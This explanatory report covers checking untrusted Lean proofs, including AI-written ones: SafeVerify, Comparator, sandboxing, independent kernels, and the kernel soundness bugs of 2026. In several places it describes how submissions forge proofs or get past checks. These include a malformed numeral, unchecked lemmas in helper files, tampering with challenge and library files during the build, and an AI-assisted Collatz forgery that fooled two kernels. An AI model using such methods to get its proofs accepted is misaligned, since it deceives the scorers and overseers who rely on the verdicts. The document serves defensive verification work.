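Lean does not require a `partial` function to terminate. SafeVerify used to reject such functions because GasStationManager built it for programming tasks, where the submitter supplies a function and a proof that it meets a specification. A function that loops forever can have the required type without ever returning an answer. Termination hardly matters in a submission that only proves a theorem. Rute noted that somebody may want a `partial` function inside a custom tactic, and Aaron Liu replied that these functions cause no soundness problems. In January 2026 GasStationManager made the ban optional through the flag `--disallow-partial`, but the documentation's list of checks still describes the ban as unconditional. The documentation for another copy of SafeVerify, on Lean's package index, does not mention the flag, so scorers should state which copy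 they ran.

SafeVerify always rejects `unsafe` code, which may break Lean's typing rules. Liu argued that tactics can safely use unsafe functions as long as the functions do not end up in the proof term. GasStationManager disagreed, because a tactic could use an unsafe function to build a corrupted proof term.

#### Checks left to the scorer

SafeVerify does not check for `implemented_by`, `extern` or `noncomputable`, which are hard to detect in an .olean file. Its documentation suggests searching the source text for them if they matter. SafeVerify also cannot protect the machine while the submission compiles, so the documentation recommends compiling in a sandbox.

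*LeanParanoia*, a tool by Oliver Dressler, does check for `implemented_by` and `extern`. It follows a theorem's dependencies, combines these checks with replay, and confirms that the basic constructors of each type are intact. It has no challenge file to compare with, and its documentation says it cannot guarantee soundness.

SafeVerify also replays only the submitted file and accepts everything that file imports. This was reasonable for its original purpose, checking single-file submissions that import only the scorer's libraries. But an AI system that submits several files can put an unchecked lemma in a helper file and cite it from the main one. Rute suggested running lean4checker on the whole project as well. The table shows how both tools should handle variants of the odd-number submission, based on their documented checks.

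| What the submission does | lean4checker on every module | SafeVerify on the main file |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts `sum_first_n_odds` without a kernel check | Rejects | Rejects |
| Inserts an unchecked lemma in an imported helper file | Rejects | Accepts |
| Declares the identity as an axiom and cites it | Accepts | Rejects |
| Changes the meaning of "+" before the theorem | Accepts | Rejects |
| Leaves the theorem out of the compiled file | Accepts | Rejects |

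### The malformed number of January 2026

Both tools accepted an apparent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Hanson (2026) posted in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* on 4 January. The axiom printout listed only `propext`. Limperg's forgery had avoided the kernel, but the kernel checked and accepted every declaration that Hanson's proof used.

Hanson exploited the way the kernel handles numbers. Lean defines the natural numbers by counting up from 0, but calculating that way would be too slow. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Run-Time Representation*, the kernel stores a numeral as a literal and uses built-in routines to add and compare literals. These routines work correctly only on well-formed numbers. Hanson used unsafe code to put a negative value where a natural number belongs. A metaprogram then placed this value in a definition and sent the definition to the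 kernel in the normal way. The kernel did not check that the literal represented a natural number.

Call the malformed number b, and let N be the ordinary number 2⁶³ − 1. The kernel's comparison routines confirmed both of these statements:

¬(b ≤ N) and ¬(N < b).

For natural numbers, either b ≤ N or N < b must hold, so the two statements contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

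Replay did not help because an .olean file stores Lean's objects much as they sit in memory. lean4checker and SafeVerify loaded the malformed number unchanged, and the kernel repeated its two wrong answers. Comparator first runs a separate program, lean4export, to write the compiled proof out as text. lean4export wrote the malformed number as 4294967296 (2³²), and Comparator read that back as an ordinary number. Since 2³² is less than 2⁶³ − 1, the first of the two statements was now false, and the proof failed.

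#### How the developers responded

GasStationManager released a fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post. SafeVerify was always meant to reject unsafe definitions, but it checked for them after the replay, which skipped them, so it found none. The new version checks for them before the replay and rejects Hanson's file.

The fix detects the unsafe definition but not the malformed number. Henrik Böving, who developed Comparator, called the natural numbers a red herring. An attacker could probably craft an .olean file by hand that contains no unsafe definition but whose expressions point to parts of memory they shouldn't. He suspected the only reason nobody had done this was that too few people in the Lean community had both the skill and the motivation.

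GasStationManager thought the kernel also had a bug, since it should handle numbers robustly if it handles them natively. Hanson doubted that the developers would want to validate every declaration sent to the kernel, because this might slow Lean down. Böving explained that Lean's kernel relies on every object being built with the language's own constructors, and that this assumption makes everyday use fast. For example, each expression carries a stored hash code, a number computed from its contents, and the kernel relies on this code to test whether two expressions are equal. He was almost willing to bet that somebody could exploit a forged one. He considered such weaknesses systemic, and likely impossible or very hard to fix in the kernel.

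Lean's later releases are consistent with his view. The notes for Lean 4.28.0, which came out six weeks after Hanson's post, list no kernel change for malformed numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a series of kernel fixes but doesn't mention malformed numbers, although one entry says only that the kernel now checks more invariants. The 4.33.0 notes distinguish bugs that survive export from bugs that only a malicious metaprogram in the same process can exploit, a setting they describe as "already known to be unsafe".

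No one reported any practical damage. Hanson pointed out that his file could in principle have claimed bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a website that pays for proofs and used SafeVerify to check them. Vadim Fomin, who runs the site, replied that it was still using play money because he hadn't been confident that the checking was robust.

### Passing the proof on as text

Hanson's file supports a rule that Lean's developers had been working towards since 2023. Untrusted code should output its proof in a plain format, and the checker should validate that output and build its own objects from it. When Limperg posted his example, Leonardo de Moura described a checker for .olean files as the short-term plan and a reader for the text format as the next step. Carneiro, who had long favoured treating Lean as a proof compiler, thought it extremely risky to run a large untrusted program and a small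 trusted one in the same memory.

GasStationManager asked how anyone could define a well-formed object, and wondered whether it was one that survives a round trip through lean4export. Böving answered that it is one built from the constructors of the safe part of Lean. A parser written in safe Lean can produce only such objects, whatever text it receives. It may still produce a false or nonsensical proof, but the kernel can reject that in the usual way.

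The export does not have to match the stored proof exactly. In Hanson's case it changed the number, so Comparator checked a slightly different proof from the one in the .olean file. This did no harm, because Comparator's verdict applies only to the text it received. If the export corrupts a valid proof, Comparator will probably reject it wrongly.

The rule moves the risk to the export program, which still has to open the untrusted .olean file and follow its pointers. Böving therefore runs lean4export in a separate process. If a crafted file takes control of that process, the attacker can send misleading text to the checker but cannot make the checker itself print "accept".

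## Building untrusted submissions in a sandbox

Every check so far reads a compiled file, but somebody has to compile the submission first. Compiling runs the submission's tactics and metaprograms with the permissions of the account that started Lean. Unless the scorer restricts that code, it can change files that the later checks depend on:

- In the challenge file, it could add the condition n < 10 to the odd-number theorem and then prove only that case. The statements would match.
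- In the library cache, the compiled Mathlib files that most scorers download instead of building, it could change the definition of a finite sum. The challenge and the solution would then both use the changed definition.
- In the checker or the Lean installation, it could replace a program with one that accepts everything.

After that, according to the Lean Language Reference, "no further meaningful checks are possible". Scorers therefore need a sandbox, an environment where a program can reach only the files and services the operator allows.

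### Comparator's configuration file

Comparator, which builds submissions in this way, takes its settings from a short configuration file. For the earlier problem that asks for a formula for the sum of the first n odd numbers, the file would look like this:

```json
{
    "challenge_module": "Challenge",
    "solution_module": "Solution",
    "theorem_names": ["formula_correct"],
    "definition_names": ["formula"],
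    "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
    "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Lean FRO's documentation explains the fields:

- `challenge_module` and `solution_module` name the two Lean files, without the extension.
- `theorem_names` lists the theorems that the solution must prove.
- `definition_names` lists the definitions that the solver may fill in. A scorer can leave this field out if the challenge has none.
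- `permitted_axioms` is the approved list for the axiom audit. Böving warned in Rute's thread that `native_decide` remains as exploitable as ever if a scorer approves its axioms.
- `enable_nanoda` adds a check by nanoda, an independently written kernel that the scorer has to install.

### What each step may read and write

Comparator relies on two helper programs. *Landrun*, by the developer Zouuup, runs another program and restricts it to a fixed list of files that it may read, write or execute. It uses Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up permissions for itself and every process it starts. The second, lean4export, opens an .olean file and writes the requested theorems and axioms, with the declarations they depend on, as plain text.

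| Step | What goes in | What the step may write | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build the challenge | `Challenge.lean` and its imports | `.lake`, the project's build directory, and `/dev` | None expected, because the scorer controls the challenge |
| 2. Export the challenge | `Challenge.olean` | `/dev` | Later changes to the compiled challenge, because Comparator already has its text |
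| 3. Build and export the solution | `Solution.lean` and its imports, then `Solution.olean` | `.lake` and `/dev` during the build, only `/dev` during the export | Changes to the challenge file, the checker or the Lean installation, and crafted .olean files that attack the program reading them |
| 4. Compare the statements | Both exported texts | No sandbox, because no submitted code runs | Changed statements and definitions |
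| 5. Check the axioms | The exported solution and the approved list | No sandbox | Unfinished proofs and added axioms |
| 6. Replay the solution | The exported solution | No sandbox | Declarations that never passed the kernel |

The directory `/dev` gives Linux programs access to devices, including the null device, which discards whatever a program writes to it. The sandboxed steps can read the entire file system. The export step sends its text directly to Comparator, so it does not need to write to the project.

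The order of the steps matters because the solution's build can write to `.lake`, which also holds the compiled challenge and usually the downloaded libraries. Comparator exports the challenge before the submitted code runs, so a submission that alters a Mathlib file changes only the solution's side. The comparison catches an altered definition in the statement, and the kernel rejects an altered lemma that lacks a valid proof. But if the scorer reuses the directory, the next challenge may be built on the altered file. Each submission therefore needs a clean copy of the project, or a library cache that the build cannot write to.

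When Böving first publicly described the design in October 2025, Comparator sandboxed only the solution and loaded the compiled challenge directly. It now treats both files the same way, although its developers believe that a trusted challenge does not need this protection and call the extra steps "additional paranoia". Böving put the checking logic, without the safeguards around it, at 176 lines of code.

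The replay runs inside Comparator's process. The developers consider this safe because the worst outcome should be that the kernel accepts a bad proof, and a kernel in a separate process would make the same mistake. This argument is weaker for memory errors, which can sometimes let an attacker take over a process. The replay has no sandbox, so an attacker who did this would have all the permissions of the user running Comparator. A scorer can reduce this risk by running all of Comparator in a container or virtual machine.

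### Comparator's assumptions

Lean FRO guarantees the verdict only under six conditions. The table adds what could go wrong if each one fails.

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The scorer controls or trusts the challenge's imports and the project's build files | A false definition in an import affects the challenge and the solution alike, so the comparison finds no difference. A build file written in Lean can also run code before the sandbox starts |
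| Nobody has compiled the solution, or any other potentially hostile file, in this environment | The earlier build may have changed the challenge, so Comparator checks the wrong statement |
| The helper programs are where Comparator looks for them | Comparator cannot run, or it runs a different program with the same name |
| Landrun works on this system, and the submission does not exploit a bug in it | The submitted code runs with all the user's permissions, as in an ordinary build |
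| Lean's kernel is correct | Comparator accepts a proof of a false statement. If nanoda is enabled, both kernels have to accept it |
| The user running Comparator has no administrator rights | Code that escapes the sandbox controls the whole machine instead of one account |

The fifth assumption has already failed. According to the Lean Language Reference, two of the soundness bugs fixed in Lean 4.33.0 affected Comparator users who did not also run an external checker.

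The rule against earlier compilation caused the most discussion in the thread where Rute asked who used Comparator. Boris Alexeev said he often compiles parts of a solution for a long time before it is finished, so he would always break the rule. Chris Henson suggested deleting the `.lake` directory or starting from a fresh copy of the project. Either step removes altered project files but not changes to the Lean installation. For the strictest check, Rute suggested keeping the challenge somewhere safe, such as an online repository, and combining it with the solution on a fresh machine where the solution has never run outside a sandbox.

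In December 2025, Rute still recommended Comparator to people who break the rule, because he thought such sophisticated attacks were beyond the AI of the time. AI has since come closer to being capable of them. According to the Lean 4.34.0 release notes (2026), an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits from a single kernel bug. Those exploits targeted the kernel and did not tamper with files, but they needed comparable skill.

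Landrun also has a documented weakness, which Comparator's developers expected Linux 7.1 to fix. Until then, they recommend starting Comparator through systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, with an extra restriction on how the process can communicate. A harness that calls Comparator directly loses this protection, and Comparator's output will look the same.

### Testing whether the sandbox works

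A sandbox can also be missing without anyone noticing. Landrun has a best-effort mode, off by default, that applies whatever restrictions the Linux version supports. On versions before 5.13, it applies none and still runs the program. Comparator comes with a substitute for landrun that does no sandboxing, for developers whose systems cannot run landrun. *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a tool for marking coursework, supports the substitute for local development but warns against using it on untrusted submissions.

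In May 2026 Lean's developers documented how they tested the sandbox for their benchmark Lean Eval. They listed 18 steps in an evaluation and identified only one that runs the submitter's code, the build of the solution. They also wrote automatic tests that run with every submission:

- A test submission tries to write to five places, four of them outside the build directory. The test passes only if those four attempts fail and the fifth succeeds.
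- The test harness places fake passwords and access keys in its environment variables, the settings that a program normally inherits from the one that started it. The test passes only if the submission sees nothing beyond an approved list of five harmless variables.

The developers separately tested whether a submission could leave a program running after the build and use it to replace the compiled solution before the export. The attempt failed because the sandbox did not let the submission start any program other than Lean. They treat this protection as fragile and repeat the test whenever they change the version of Lean, landrun or Comparator. Replacing the file might not have helped the submission much, since the new file would still have to pass the comparison, the axiom check and the replay.

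The harness around the sandbox must be secured as carefully as the sandbox itself. Lean Eval's preparation step runs outside the sandbox, so it must not build anything the submitter controls. A change in April 2026 broke this rule. The developers reversed the change in May and now allow the step to run only two commands, one that resolves the project's dependencies and one that downloads Mathlib's compiled files.

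### Containers, virtual machines and pre-built files

Landrun is one of several ways to isolate a build. Voss (2025), in *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, described a service that uses a language model to turn users' text into Lean code and then runs it. He suspected that this allowed arbitrary code execution. Sebastian Ullrich pointed him to Mathlib's automated builds, which use landrun, and Luis Scoccola said he used Docker containers.

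A container gives a program its own view of the file system but shares the host's operating system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel may let the program escape. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system and isolates the program better, but it takes longer to start and uses more memory. Both protect the host, but neither protects the challenge file if the challenge and the submission share a container or virtual machine. Comparator's inner sandbox addresses that problem, and it works well inside a fresh virtual machine for each submission.

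The scorer can also have the submission built elsewhere, for instance on a separate machine that the scorer discards afterwards. If the `.lake` directory already contains a complete build, Comparator does not rebuild the solution, so the scorer no longer has to trust landrun to contain the submission's code during the build. The scorer must still copy the files to the checking machine without compromising it. The .olean file remains untrusted, and lean4export opens it in a sandbox as before.

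Under a stricter rule, the submitter would build the solution, run lean4export and send only the exported text, so the scorer would never run submitted code or open a submitted .olean file. Comparator's documented interface starts from Lean files, so the scorer would need to adapt it. The submitter would need the scorer's exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, since even a small difference in a library definition could make the statements fail to match. The scorer also could not confirm that published source code produced the text, which matters for benchmarks that release accepted proofs.

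### Limits on time, memory and network access

A submission can exhaust the machine's resources without escaping the sandbox, for instance with a tactic that never stops. Comparator's configuration file has no setting for time or memory limits, and landrun lists resource controls only as a planned feature. The scorer has to set these limits through the operating system, a container or a virtual machine.

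In October 2025 Böving measured 20 seconds to check a solution to an Erdős problem on one core of a fast desktop processor, with Mathlib's compiled files already downloaded. Building, exporting and parsing, which come before the comparison, took most of that time. The time limit has to allow for these steps, and slower machines need more time. The harness should record timeouts separately from rejections, because a correct proof can run out of time.

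The limits need to cover the replay as well as the build, since a short proof can make the kernel do an enormous calculation. Lean 4.34.0 therefore limits each natural number that the kernel computes to 128 MB, although a scorer can raise the limit. The same release fixed a bug that allowed a proof of False on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, so a memory limit below that would probably have blocked the attack. Since Lean 4.33.0, the kernel has also stopped at a fixed recursion depth. Previously the cut-off depended on the machine, so a deeply nested proof could pass on one computer and fail on another.

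The sandboxed build can read the whole file system, so a submission with internet access could send out passwords or other people's private solutions. It could also download a proof during the build. By default, Landrun blocks TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, but only on Linux 6.7 or later. It does not yet restrict UDP, another common protocol. A scorer can disconnect the whole machine from the network and keep secrets off it.

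Without a network connection, the build cannot download Mathlib, so the scorer has to fetch the library cache before any submitted code runs. Lean FRO accepts this if the scorer trusts the cache to contain the expected definitions. *Lean Eval* supports several libraries besides Mathlib and restores only the compiled files that a solution imports. It finds them by reading the import lines as text, without running the solution. If a file is missing, the script stops instead of starting a long build. In official scoring, the sandbox has read-only access to the shared cache, so one submission cannot alter the libraries that the next one uses.

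### From the AIMO competitions to Lean's own tools

Lean FRO developed Comparator to support the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) competitions, with feedback from their organizers. It wanted to reliably score Lean proofs written by language models on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Lean FRO created the repository in June 2025. In October the documentation still carried a warning that nobody had independently tested the program against malicious input.

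Few AI developers seem to have used Comparator at first. When Rute asked at the end of December 2025, Alexeev said he had not used it, and Thomas Zhu said the Seed-Prover team had not either. Apart from the type comparison described earlier, that team checked only for errors, `sorry` warnings and non-standard axioms, which does not stop submitted code from changing files. Zhu said the team might look into Comparator and asked for a tagged release for every Lean version.

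Installation was a common complaint. Rute called the landrun requirement "quite onerous", since nothing else in the Lean ecosystem needs Linux or the Go programming language. James Hanson first got an error because Lean did not recognise the challenge as something to build. Böving replied with a complete example project that declared both files in its build settings. The export then failed because lean4export could not read the .olean file, and Böving explained that lean4export must be built with the same Lean version as the project. Hanson matched the versions on a release candidate of Lean 4.27.0 but still got the error, and succeeded only after going back to a release candidate of 4.26.0.

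Comparator, Lean FRO's tool, also rejected a valid proof. In a December 2025 thread about it, Jason Gross reported that a tiny file using the axiom `Quot.sound` failed because the constant `Eq`, Lean's definition of equality, was not defined in the kernel. Böving suspected that the replay code taken from lean4checker added the axiom before the definition it needed. Larger projects had not hit the problem because they usually load `Eq` earlier for another reason.

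The day after Zhu's request, Kim Morrison tagged versions of Comparator and lean4export for the Lean 4.27.0 candidate and announced that future Lean releases would create such tags automatically. By October 2026, Reservoir listed 33 versions. *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* now rebuilds students' work with Comparator instead of relying on its own Lean session.

Lean Eval has also become simpler to install. According to Reservoir's June 2026 copy of its instructions, users had to install landrun, lean4export and Comparator separately. Comparator, the exporter, the Lean checker and nanoda now come with Lean, so users no longer have to build an exporter that matches their Lean version, as Hanson had to. Lean Eval also replaced landrun with bubblewrap, another Linux sandboxing program. The reasons may have been similar to those in *linux-sandbox* (2026), part of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, whose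 developers added bubblewrap for more uniform file isolation and finer control over network access. Users still have to install bubblewrap themselves, and on Ubuntu 24.04 the installer may need administrator rights to set it up.

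## Independent kernels and the soundness bugs of 2026

Comparator's verdict depends on Lean's kernel being correct. That assumption failed several times in July and August 2026, and AI models helped find at least five of the bugs responsible. Replay doesn't catch these bugs, because the same kernel repeats the error. A scorer can also give the exported proof to an external checker, and count the proof only if both kernels accept it.

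Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts 1 forged proof in 100. If their failures are independent, the chance that both accept a given forgery is

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000.

The second factor is the chance that the second kernel accepts a forgery the first has accepted. If the two kernels share code or design mistakes, that chance could be one in two. Both would then accept 1 forgery in 200, fifty times as many as if their errors were independent. If the second kernel is a copy of the first, the figure stays at 1 in 100.

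The calculation also treats forgeries as a random sample. A prover in training may make a million bad attempts, and at a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 about a hundred would pass. A submitter who knows one bug in each kernel can exploit both in one file, which then passes every time. In July 2026 a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, got past two kernels this way.

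### nanoda, Lean4Lean and the Arena

Nanoda, written in Rust by Chris Bailey, is the external checker that Lean users run most. It reads the text that lean4export produces and does not read .olean files. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean and also uses the project to prove results about Lean's logic.

In January 2026, Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, opened Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for proof checkers. It runs every listed checker on the same files and publishes the results. Each file is an exported proof in a format based on JSON, a common text format for data (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). The files are long because every part of every expression gets its own entry, which refers to other entries by number. Hanson counted 572 lines in the export of `Nat.add_succ`, a theorem with a one-line proof.

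There are three kinds of test:

- Invalid proofs, which a checker should reject. Many are forgeries that exploited a bug in some kernel.
- Valid proofs, which it should accept. They range from tiny examples, meant as a tutorial for people writing a checker, to the whole of Mathlib, whose export is 5.9 GB.
- Corner cases with no expected answer, which do not affect the score.

A checker may also decline a test, for instance because it does not support some feature, and the Arena counts crashes and timeouts as declined. The Arena ranks checkers by fewest wrongly accepted proofs, breaking ties by fewest wrongly rejected proofs, then speed on Mathlib, then fewest declined tests.

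The corner cases exist because Lean's kernel has no complete specification apart from its own behaviour. On the first day, Hanson noticed that the Arena marked nanoda down for accepting a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Breitner agreed that nobody could prove False this way, but the official kernel and Lean4Lean both rejected such declarations, and he thought checkers should give the same result. Bailey added the check within the hour. In February Breitner asked whether an external checker should copy every oddity of the official kernel, including its failure to accept some valid proofs.

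Rute wanted the Arena to test complete submissions too, with challenge files and attempts to tamper with the file system. Breitner preferred to limit it to whether an exported proof is good or bad. A good result in the Arena therefore does not show whether a harness compares statements or isolates the build.

The site had 5 checkers in February 2026. By 28 November it listed 36, along with 97 invalid tests, 150 valid tests and 30 corner cases. The table shows six of the checkers.

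| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted, of 97 | Valid proofs not accepted, of 150 | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 2 declined | 96 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 2 declined | 16.0 minutes |
| Official kernel, Lean 4.35.0 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 7 rejected | 40.3 minutes |
| tenet | C# | 0 | 0 | 47.3 minutes |

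The times are processor instruction counts divided by an assumed rate of 6 billion per second, so they do not depend on the machine and do not reflect any speedup from parallel work. Bailey attributed nanoda's speed to its single purpose, which lets it use simpler data structures and memory management than a kernel that also serves an interactive system.

Eleven of the 36 entries, including the official kernel, gave the expected answer on all 247 tests. A perfect score shows that a checker handles the forgeries people have already contributed. It is weaker evidence about new ones, since the suite keeps growing as people find bugs. In June the suite had 49 invalid tests, about half as many as in November.

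A second kernel can also reject valid proofs. Lean4Lean rejected seven, of which five were performance tests and two were larger developments, including a 1.5 GB file called `navier-stokes-euler`. A scorer who required its approval could expect complaints from honest submitters. The two files that nanoda declined are tiny tests of unusual numbering in the export format and matter much less in practice.

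### The bugs in order

The table lists the soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed between July and September 2026. The numbers come from Lean's public tracker, which uses one numbering series for bug reports and fixes. The table omits January's malformed-number bug, which relied on a corrupted .olean file, and the string-slicing bug, which Trail of Bits does not count as a kernel soundness issue.

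| Bug | Found by | Check that was missing | First release with the fix | Could it fool Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #14484 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No free variables in the value of an `opaque` declaration | 4.32.1, 22 July | No |
| #14576 | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Type check of phantom arguments in nested inductive types | 4.32.2, 28 July | Yes |
| #14609 | Not named in the release notes | A check in the module system | 4.33.0, 10 August | No |
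| #14613 | Not named in the release notes | Recognition of universe levels that may turn out to be Prop | 4.33.0, 10 August | Yes |
| #14616 | Not named in the release notes | Ban on names reserved for the kernel's own auxiliary types | 4.33.0, 10 August | No |
| #14806 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Equality answers that do not depend on earlier questions | 4.33.1, 21 August | Probably, unless nanoda also ran |
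| #14807 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | An error when the kernel cannot tell whether a type is a proposition | 4.33.1, 21 August | Probably, even with nanoda |
| #14838 | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Protection against an overflowing reference count | 4.33.1, 21 August | Possibly, with at least 18 GB of free memory |

The release notes give explicit verdicts on Comparator for the first five bugs. The verdicts for the last three are inferences from how the forgeries worked.

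#### A variable nobody had introduced

The first bug concerned `opaque` declarations. Lean checks the value of an `opaque` constant once and never unfolds it afterwards. Like any other value, it must not contain free variables, which are variables that no binder introduces. When a proof begins "let n be a number" or "suppose that P holds", the corresponding Lean term has a binder that introduces n or the assumption. A proof that contains a free variable may rest on an assumption that nobody has stated or proved.

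The kernel rejected free variables in the values of definitions and theorems but had no such check for `opaque` declarations. According to the Lean 4.32.1 release notes (2026), a malicious metaprogram could use the gap to make the kernel accept a proof of False or of any other theorem.

To exploit the bug, the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat by cruder methods, such as writing a theorem directly into the environment, as Limperg had done in 2023. Comparator was never exposed because its kernel runs outside the submission's process. The bug mattered to scorers who trusted the session that compiled the submission.

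#### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published a Lean project, produced with AI assistance, that claimed to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. The project contained no `sorry`.

The project exploited the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is one that a list of constructors defines, as 0 and "add one" define the natural numbers. In a nested type, the new type appears inside another one:

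```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree here is a node with a list of smaller trees. For this definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of `List` that can hold only trees, and does its checks on the copy.

The bug involved phantom parameters, which are parameters that no constructor field mentions. For example, values of a type `Tagged A` might contain just a number, with `A` serving only as a label. When the kernel copied a nested occurrence of such a type, it left out the argument for `A` and so never checked it. An ill-typed expression in that position could lead to a proof of False.

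Lean's elaborator checks the argument, so an ordinary definition could not trigger the bug. A metaprogram had to send the declaration directly to the kernel. But exporting to text preserved the bad declaration, and Comparator accepted the result, according to the Lean 4.32.2 release notes (2026).

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, quotes long passages from Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, which gives the timeline of the repair. Kumar published the project on 25 July. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and the patched release came out the same day. The new code checks the types of the arguments that used to vanish.

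Kumar's original project had also passed a version of nanoda that was about a week old. nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug and did inspect the vanishing argument, but the older version had a different bug in how it checked projections, the expressions that take a field out of a structure. A projection names the structure's type and gives the field's number, and the older nanoda did not verify the type name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug separately, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug.

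Kumar's file used one expression to get past both kernels. The official kernel never inspected the position where the expression sat, and the old nanoda failed to detect the wrong type name in the expression's projection. The two bugs were unrelated, as the 1-in-10,000 calculation requires, but the file was built to exploit both rather than hitting them by chance.

It is unclear how an AI system came to combine them. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that several people found such bugs in the same weeks because models strong enough to find them had just become available. Either way, a second kernel protected only users who had updated it within the previous week.

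Another report, Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), reached the security mailing list oss-security on 2 August. It described a malicious metaprogram that made the kernel accept 0 = 1 with no axioms and full checking switched on. According to the title, the cause was projections of nested inductive types, so this may be the bug that Lean's developers had patched five days earlier, or a closely related one.

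#### Five repairs and some hardening

Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August. The kernel section of its release notes in The Lean Language Reference lists twelve changes. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The other six harden the kernel or fix lesser errors.

Of the three new soundness bugs, #14613 was the most serious for scorers because it affected Comparator. It concerns the special status of propositions. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. To stay consistent, the kernel must stop anyone from reading data back out of a proof. Suppose that p and q both proved the proposition P, that p contained the value `true` and q contained `false`, and that a function f could read the value. Since p = q,

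true = f(p) = f(q) = false,

which is a contradiction.

The kernel therefore needs to recognise propositions reliably. They belong to the lowest universe, Prop, but a definition can specify its universe by an expression with variables, which may equal Prop for some values. The old kernel failed to recognise some of these expressions. The fixed kernel treats a type as a possible proposition when its universe level might normalise to Prop.

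The bug behind #14616 was simpler. The kernel gives its auxiliary copies names containing `_nested`, and a submission could use such a name for something else. The kernel now rejects these names in submitted declarations. Neither this bug nor #14609, a fault in Lean's module system, affected Comparator.

#### Answers that depended on earlier questions

The next three reports came from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. According to the notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three need a deliberately constructed input. They matter for proofs from untrusted sources but pose no danger to people who compile only their own code.

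The first bug, #14806, involved the kernel's stored results of past comparisons. The kernel often checks whether two expressions are definitionally equal. Its test is sound but incomplete, meaning that a positive result is always right, while a negative result may only mean that the kernel failed to establish the equality. The test can therefore confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet return a negative result for a and c.

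To save time, the kernel stored confirmed equalities in a union-find structure, which groups equal expressions and merges two groups whenever a member of one is confirmed equal to a member of the other. After the first two comparisons, a, b and c were in one group, so the kernel accepted a and c as equal. The result for the same pair therefore depended on what the kernel had compared before.

A change of answer does harm when two objects must match but the kernel builds them at different times. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, which is the general form of proof by induction, and a computation rule for how the recursor behaves on each constructor. According to the Lean 4.33.1 release notes (2026), a crafted input made the recursor's type and its rule disagree, which was enough to derive False. An OpenAI agent built two forgeries from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

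The Lean Kernel Arena keeps such cases as permanent tests. In *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a recursor's rule omits an induction hypothesis, and the forgery works only if different expressions have the same hash code, because the cache drew its indirect conclusions only for expressions with equal codes. In January Böving had expected attackers to forge the hash codes stored in .olean files. The text file in this test stores no hash codes, so the collision has to occur in the codes that the checker computes itself.

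The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* exploits the same defect for another purpose. It constructs three functions on the Booleans. The kernel accepts the first as equal to the second and the second as equal to the third, both by proof irrelevance, but rejects a direct comparison of the first and third because the proofs inside them have different types. The test then makes the kernel give inconsistent results on whether a structure is a proposition, extracts a Boolean from that structure, and derives true = false.

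Lean's developers replaced the union-find structure with a plain cache that stores each pair of expressions separately. As a precaution, they also changed how the kernel handles the recursors it generates, which it used to install without rechecking. Since #14808, it checks each recursor's type and checks that each computation rule returns a result of the promised type. Checking only that the rule had some valid type would have been too weak, since a step that is missing an argument is still a well-typed function.

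#### One bug in two kernels

Selsam's second report, #14807, concerned the function that decides whether a type is a proposition. The function computed the expression's type, reduced it as far as possible and checked whether the result was Prop. For some crafted expressions, the reduction got stuck at a result that was not a universe. The function should have raised an error, but it returned "not a proposition". The kernel then didn't apply its rule against reading data out of proofs, which made it possible to prove False.

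nanoda accepted this forgery too. No one had to combine two bugs, as in the Collatz file, because the same mistake was in both programs. A scorer who had enabled nanoda in Comparator, with the latest version of everything, would probably have accepted the false theorem. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the bug.

They also found a second copy of the faulty test in the kernel's code for inductive types, which the first repair had missed, and corrected it separately. By November both the official kernel and nanoda rejected every invalid proof in the Arena.

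The third report, #14838, described a memory bug in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object and frees the object when the count reaches zero. The count has 32 bits, and a crafted proof could make it overflow, causing Lean to reuse memory that was still in use. An attacker could extend this into a proof of False. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

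Lean 4.33.1 also addressed a risk in GMP, an external arithmetic library. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used 6.1.2. The official releases now use 6.3.0. Before this change, only a kernel with different arithmetic code could have caught such an error.

Lean's developers have not published how long the August repairs took after the reports reached them, as they did for the Collatz bug.

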